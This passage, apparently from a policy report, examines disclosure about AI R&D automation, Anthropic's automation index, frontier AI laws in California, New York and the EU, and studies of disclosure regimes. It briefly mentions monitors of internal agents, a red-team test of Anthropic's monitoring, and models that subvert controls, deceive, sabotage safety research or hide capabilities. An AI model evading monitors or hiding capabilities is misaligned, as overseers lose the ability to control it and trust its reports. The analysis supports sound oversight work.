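Developers have reasons to resist disclosure. Figures on how much computing power goes to internal models could reveal their research strategy and might push competitors to automate faster. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a model with goals of its own, get around it. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers could publish summaries, delay some information, and give the sensitive parts only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. To limit the work involved, the researchers would ask for new test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

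Their answer on reputation is weaker. They concede that a regulator might find a company's practices concerning, but argue that exposure benefits the company because it can then fix problems early. That may be true over ten years, but a company about to sell shares or release a product may well disagree, which is a reason to make such disclosures compulsory rather than rely on goodwill.

A list of this kind shows how a company uses its models, but not how much of its research they have taken over. Test scores are a poor guide too, because a model that does well on research problems in a test may do little in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore proposes tracking the automation itself, through measures such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, and how a company divides its research budget between equipment and staff.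 If a company's spending on computing rises from 60 to 80 percent of its research budget, machines may be doing more of the work, or chips may have become more expensive. Because no single measure tracks automation perfectly, the paper recommends using several with different weaknesses.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a first attempt at such a measure, the *R&D Automation Index*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

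Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026). This is consistent with the earlier figure, since an engineer can plan every step of a project and have Claude write nearly all of the code. But a minister who had heard only the earlier figure would have a rather different idea of how far automation had gone.

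An outsider checking the index would first need to know what the 26 percent is a percentage of. Suppose Claude leads 26 of every 100 tasks, but these tasks, mostly small repairs, would take up 5 percent of the staff's time. The index would be 26 percent if it counted tasks and 5 percent if it counted time. The choice of records also affects the index, because people may discuss an impressive piece of automated work at length on Slack and never mention an afternoon of routine debugging.

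The outsider would also need to test the rating model. Most of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the line between them is a matter of judgement, so small errors can have a large effect on the index. For example, Claude might really have led 15 percent of the work and collaborated on another 75 percent. If the rating model put 15 percent of that collaborative work one level too high and made no other mistakes, the index would still come out at 26 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a problem, along with the lack of a standard method.

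The February figure is some reassurance, because a very generous rater would probably have found more than 1 percent then too, but only if the same model rated both months with the same instructions. A better check would be for outside researchers and another company's model to rate a random mix of February and August records with the dates removed. If they also found a large increase, the trend would be believable even if the exact level wasn't.

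Anthropic released figures on supervision alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. A rate that low could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detects it. To tell which, someone has to attempt harmful actions deliberately and count how many the monitor misses. Charnock and colleagues mention a small exercise of this sort, in which a researcher from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

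Asking a developer's staff is cheaper than any of these methods, but it hasn't worked well so far. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees in early 2026 to argue that its best model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the survey's wording and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey and interview staff instead, which would make the answers more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

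In METR's later work at Anthropic, employees' estimates and benchmark scores gave very different results. METR had access to internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things, since someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. Treating the employees' estimate as the speed of AI progress would therefore be a serious error.

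METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

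Readers can't retrace most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the causes of the speed-up, but a much weaker one for withholding details of the automation index. Anthropic could publish its rating instructions, and how often human raters agree with Claude, without teaching a competitor anything about training a better model.

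## What the law makes developers publish

Anthropic chose to publish its automation index and chose what to leave out, but developers have less choice about some other information. Three laws require developers of frontier models to explain how they test for serious dangers and to report what they find: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU's AI Act. These laws leave developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but the authorities can then hold them to the threshold they set.

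### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later training toward that threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

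How much a developer must disclose depends on its revenue. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A subsidiary of a big technology company can therefore count as large even if it earns nothing itself. Money from investors isn't revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised billions but has no sales doesn't count as large, however capable its model is.

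New York now uses the same two thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the act originally applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that defined large developers by their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The start-up with no sales, which would probably have faced the full duties under the original act, now escapes most of them.

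The EU's AI Act covers many more models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could do harm on a large scale. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. The act has no revenue test, though small companies can report in less detail.

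The American laws also cover a narrower set of dangers. They define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Thousands of separate small frauds would probably not qualify, however much they cost in total. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice start from a set list of risks and must then look for others their model might pose.

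### What the public gets and what the authorities get

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company sets its danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

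Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, at or before release. A smaller frontier developer's report needs little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

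A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Most of the RAISE Act has the same wording, but the version the New York State Senate published goes further in a few places. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", and a developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and share the cost of running the scheme. The responsible office, within the Department of Financial Services, can add rules on reporting and publication, so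 New York's requirements may grow without a new act.

In Europe, the AI Act itself requires developers to publish fairly little. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them. The article reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* also requires developers of those models to test them and to assess and reduce the risks.

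The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 requires developers that don't follow an approved code or standard to show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. Signatories send the AI Office their whole safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the day they release a model, they also send a *model report* with the test results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

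The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can skip the summary for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Europeans may therefore learn more about a new model's dangers from what developers publish under California's law than from what they publish under the EU's.

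| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
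| Public documents | Safety framework and transparency report | Same, plus a state list of large developers | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Full framework and model report |
| When due | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months, or on another schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Framework within five business days of approval; model report by release, or up to 15 business days later |
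| What developers may redact | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | Same as California | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, also sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Highest fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

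All three also require developers to report serious incidents.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer that redacts a document under either American law must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the full version for five years, but neither law requires it to send that version to the state. Officials who suspect that a company has removed an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret would first have to find a way to obtain the full version.

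Both laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception should protect a company that honestly reports a test later found to be flawed, but not one that claims to have run a test it skipped. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the clauses that set the fines mention only large ones, which leaves a gap in the penalties for smaller companies.

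The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The code has no direct equivalent of the American ban on misleading the public.

Maximum fines differ widely between jurisdictions. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the European maximum would be about $300 million. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original $30 million would have been only 0.3% of this developer's annual revenue.

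### One release under the three laws

Suppose a Californian developer with $10 billion in revenue has signed the European code. On 1 March 2027 it releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations to customers in the United States and Europe. Its engineers have used the model since November. In the company's tests, the model gave novices real help with one step in making a pathogen when it had no safeguards, but refused almost every such request with them on. An outside firm spent two weeks repeating some of the tests and wrote a report.

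On launch day, anyone can read the company's framework, including how it decides that a model is too dangerous. In the transparency report, the company summarizes the weapons assessment and its result, and discloses that an outside firm took part. It has probably removed any mention of which step the model helped with, citing public safety, and few people would object. The company also publishes a summary of the training content, for the EU. But it doesn't have to publish the test questions, the model's answers or the outside firm's report.

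California's Office of Emergency Services can read the same public documents. It should also have at least one confidential summary, perhaps from January, of the risks the company saw in letting its engineers use the model. It does not receive the redacted passages or the data behind the transparency report. New York's office has much the same information, plus the names of the company's owners and a contact there.

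The AI Office has far more information. The company had to approve its framework at least two weeks before the launch, by 15 February, so the office has an unredacted copy by 22 February. The model report gives the results of all tests relevant to systemic risk and explains how staff tried to get the model's best performance. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model shows its full capability. It also includes the outside firm's report, if confidentiality agreements allow, and a broad outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

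For each relevant test, the model report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. These samples are useful because they can show why a model failed. For example, they might show that a model failed 90 percent of the virology tasks because a piece of software kept crashing, which a table of results could miss. The AI Office can ask for more samples if the first ones raise doubts.

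However, the AI Office may not have all of this on launch day. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 March. At launch, the company would send an interim report with its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable and anything that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a new training technique. The public could then be using the model for three weeks before the office has the test results.

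The release does not need approval from any of the three authorities. If the company had kept the model for its own staff, it would not have had to produce a transparency report or a model report. The main new documents would have been the confidential summaries for the American states.

### Holding developers to their own promises

Under all three regimes, a frontier developer decides which test results would count as dangerous and what it will do about them. This is unusual; a car maker, for example, must meet emission limits that a regulator has set. In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

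There is a good case for letting developers choose their own tests. If lawmakers had written a particular virology exam into a statute in 2023, developers might still be running it long after every new model could pass it. The European code describes finding the most effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, and lets developers use alternatives that achieve equal or better results. California's legislators could also build on the frameworks that major developers already published voluntarily, though they noted that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

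SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer that skips a test it promised to run. Before the law, the developer risked little more than bad publicity. A company can still lower its standards, but it has to publish the change and give reasons, so journalists and rival companies can see it.

The weakness is that a developer can meet its commitments by committing to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

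These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and companies in a young field can't be expected to match the nuclear industry. The scores also reflect what companies had written down before SB 53 took effect, rather than what they did. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

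The American laws may encourage developers to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model provides significant help. Both test a model that raises the rate by 25 points, and both release it. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second can say that it considered appropriate measures. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Until a court decides, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the first company to make its commitment vaguer.

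The European code deals with this better, at least on paper. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate the model. They must also explain why staying within these levels keeps the risk acceptable, and estimate when they will reach the next one. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office can reject a weak framework even if the company follows it. How effective this is depends on how strictly the office interprets words like "appropriate", which the code uses often.

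Officials reading these documents need to know the threshold before they can interpret the result. "Below our threshold for biological risk" can mean that a model gave almost no help, or that the company has set a very high threshold. If two companies use different thresholds, the same sentence in their transparency reports may describe quite different levels of danger.

### Amendments and federal pre-emption

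Apart from New York's, these laws changed little in 2026. The EU amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk systems took effect in July 2026, but the European Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 53. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the state should update its definitions of frontier models and developers. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders could check that the law covers a company, which is hard now because developers often don't publish how much computing power they use.

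The larger uncertainty is whether Congress will override the state laws, a step known as pre-emption. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has since published a plan for a single national standard, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on pre-emption. But none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

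Political pressure can still stop new state laws. In 2026, Utah considered a bill with the same thresholds as California's law (10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue). According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

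In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main attempt at a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their June draft, which would have suspended state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the Californian and New York laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would instead set a minimum standard and let states keep more protective laws. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

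Under that version, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. This could be difficult when a state law is stricter than the federal one in some respects and weaker in others. For example, a state might require a more detailed framework but impose smaller fines.

The technology industry's main argument for pre-emption is that companies can't easily follow different rules in 50 states. That is a fair complaint about some AI laws but a weak one about these, because New York rewrote its act to match California's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws on both the European code and SB 53, which suggests that one document could meet much of what all three regimes require.

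The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate between a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate about whether federal law should override state laws. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and will take control in January, when the RAISE Act also comes into force. A complete override of the state laws looks less likely than it did a year ago, but a federal minimum standard could still change what developers have to publish.

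## Studies of what disclosure rules have produced

California's maximum fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, but there is an old argument in economics that most companies will disclose without being forced to. Companies with good news publish it, customers assume the worst about companies that stay silent, and eventually nearly every company publishes. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981.

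Suppose five developers have safety practices of quality 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it at no cost, but customers don't know it unless the developer publishes it. If nobody publishes, customers treat all five as average, which is 50. The developers at 70 and 90 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. Customers then know that a silent developer must be at 10, 30 or 50, and treat it as a 30. Now the developer at 50 gains by publishing. That leaves 10 and 30, which average 20, so the developer at 30 publishes too. Only the developer at 10 stays silent, and customers can work out its number. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

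### Where the argument breaks down

The argument holds only if companies can easily prove their claims, and developers can rarely do that for claims about AI safety. A restaurant can put a hygiene certificate in its window, but a developer that says its model won't help anyone build a weapon has nothing comparable, because checking the claim takes access to the model, expert testers and often weeks of work. If the developer at 10 can publish the same reassuring report as the developer at 90, all five will publish one, and customers will still treat each of them as a 50. A legal ban on false statements makes lying riskier, but the developer at 10 can still publish accurate results from easy tests.

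Unravelling also requires customers to know that a silent developer is withholding a result. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each level of quality, and only one of each pair has tested its model. Customers can't tell which ones have. The developers with results of 50, 70 and 90 publish them. The other seven stay silent. Five of them ran no test and have an average quality of 50, and two had results of 10 and 30. The average across all seven is about 41, so customers assume that every silent developer has that quality. The two with bad results are better off staying silent, so the unravelling stops. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

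### How much companies publish

Since 2023, researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to track what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it.

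The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen and badly on new ones.

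The average score had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the latest fall must come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies, including Chinese ones. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but left them out in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, compared with 2 for Amazon and 5 for Anthropic. The 2024 rise also needs caution, because much of it came from information in reports that companies could submit for the first time that year.

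One company's score of 95 has not led the others to catch up, although the theory that disclosure unravels predicts that it would put pressure on them to do so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses, and those customers may ask more questions before signing a contract. If so, the theory would hold where buyers know what to ask for.

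The index can't yet show what the new laws have achieved, because it came out in December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but the scores don't measure safety. The difference was mostly on matters such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

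Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on what the companies promised rather than how much they disclosed, and the median score was 18 percent. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can point to the line it disputes. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

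Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75 percent on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20 percent, but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much precision, but banks have had risk officers for decades, so a developer has less excuse for not having one.

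Stelling and colleagues scored whether the document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to give reasons for material changes, so repeating the study would be a fair early test of that requirement.

### What an outsider would need

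Scores like these measure whether a company has published something on a subject. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether anyone else could check what the company published. It sorts safety claims into five types and lists what an outsider would need in order to repeat the work behind each.

| Type of claim | What an outsider would need | What is usually missing |
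|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful requests | The requests, the rules for judging replies, the exact model version | The requests, the raters' instructions, the reason for the pass mark |
| Training made the model less toxic | The training settings, the program that scored answers during training, the test procedure, the earlier model | The scoring program and the test procedure |
| Outside testers found no significant help with weapons | The test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, what the test covered | The protocol and the reasons for the threshold |
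| The model resists attempts to get around its safeguards | The attempts, the principles used in training, the scoring guide, the exact model version | The attempts and the scoring guide |
| The model poses a low risk overall | The method, what it covered, the testers' qualifications, the scoring criteria | A clear method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

A reported result can depend heavily on small details that the developer leaves out. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests and reports that it refused 94 percent of them. In 100 of the 940 replies counted as refusals, the model gave a warning and then the instructions. A stricter judge would count those as failures and report 84 percent. Readers can't tell which standard the developer used unless they can see the judging rules and the replies.

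The paper's main criticism is that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. Researchers can usually rerun a test of how well a model recognises images, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release may come with only a paragraph of prose and no protocol for checking it. Even comparatively open companies leave gaps in what they disclose. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI ran its own evaluation. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

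The table in this position paper reflects its authors' judgement, not a count of published claims. Their statement that companies "almost never" release something is likewise not a measured frequency. The transparency index does support the general point about missing methods. Repeating a test is also a limited safeguard, because a badly designed test will give the same wrong answer again.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that publishing some of this material would be dangerous. They propose that researchers publish what they safely can and show sensitive evidence to reviewers in confidence. If reviewers can't see the evidence even in confidence, researchers may include the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Officials could sensibly apply the same rule when reading a system card. The proposal itself would cover few of the most important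 claims, because it applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and developers can publish system cards without a conference's approval.

### New York City's hiring law

The frontier laws are too recent for a study of their long-term effects, but New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool.

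The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 45 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and only requires employers to publish the figures.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, much as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so warehouses or restaurants may publish these documents at a different rate.

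The researchers couldn't show that any of the roughly 95 percent of employers with no posted audit had broken the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations. A company that gives a program's score half the weight in its decisions, and no other criterion as much, must publish an audit. A company that uses the same program but gives its score 30 percent of the weight and the interview 40 percent need not. Applicants can't see these weights on the companies' websites.

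Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one that falls outside the law, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. An employer with no notice on its website may have emailed the notice to applicants. In either case, the employer may also be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and all 23 may have been right.

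As in the example of the ten developers, employers with bad results can hide among those with nothing to report, and there are signs that some do. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

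Unravelling works only if silence looks worse than a bad result, and to these employers silence looked better. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might well advise a client with a bad audit that breaking the disclosure law is the cheaper risk.

More searching also turned up few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 list of large American companies. The city kept no central collection, and employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record of whether a tool had improved.

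Many of the audits they found also had missing data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but it also rejects another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 40 were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.64. That is the worst case, and the true ratio is probably between the two, but a reader of the summary can't tell. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools with acceptable published ratios could often be below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data.

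### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law over the law's first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the city's reviewers weren't checking very much.

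The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the city hadn't checked whether its system was capturing the complaints people made. When state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. The low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

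The city's choice of companies was a bigger problem than the quality of its reviews. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had already identified all 32 as having published an audit. The city's check therefore missed employers that had not published one, including any that were breaking the law by not doing so. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better training and closer reviews of audits, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

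SB 53 should avoid the worst of this, because whether it covers a company depends on computing power and revenue, not on how the company describes its own decisions. People would also notice if one of the few large developers had no safety framework on its website. Omissions within a document are harder to interpret. If a transparency report doesn't mention a particular danger, the developer may not have tested for it, or may have decided that the result didn't belong in the report. Developers also decide whether their own safeguards apply to a particular model, which was the subject of the first prominent dispute under the law.

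### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

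OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

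A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was explaining an existing commitment or changing it. A framework doesn't restrain a developer much if the developer can use the document announcing a release to settle what the framework means. But people who write frameworks can't foresee every case, and punishing every clarification would give companies another reason to be vague.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone would have to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution".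 A model can do such tasks with a person steering it, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's position, but it shows how much that position depends on a definition that OpenAI controls.

No ruling or penalty over the allegation had become public by the end of November 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under the act itself, because private parties have no right to sue over a developer's non-compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

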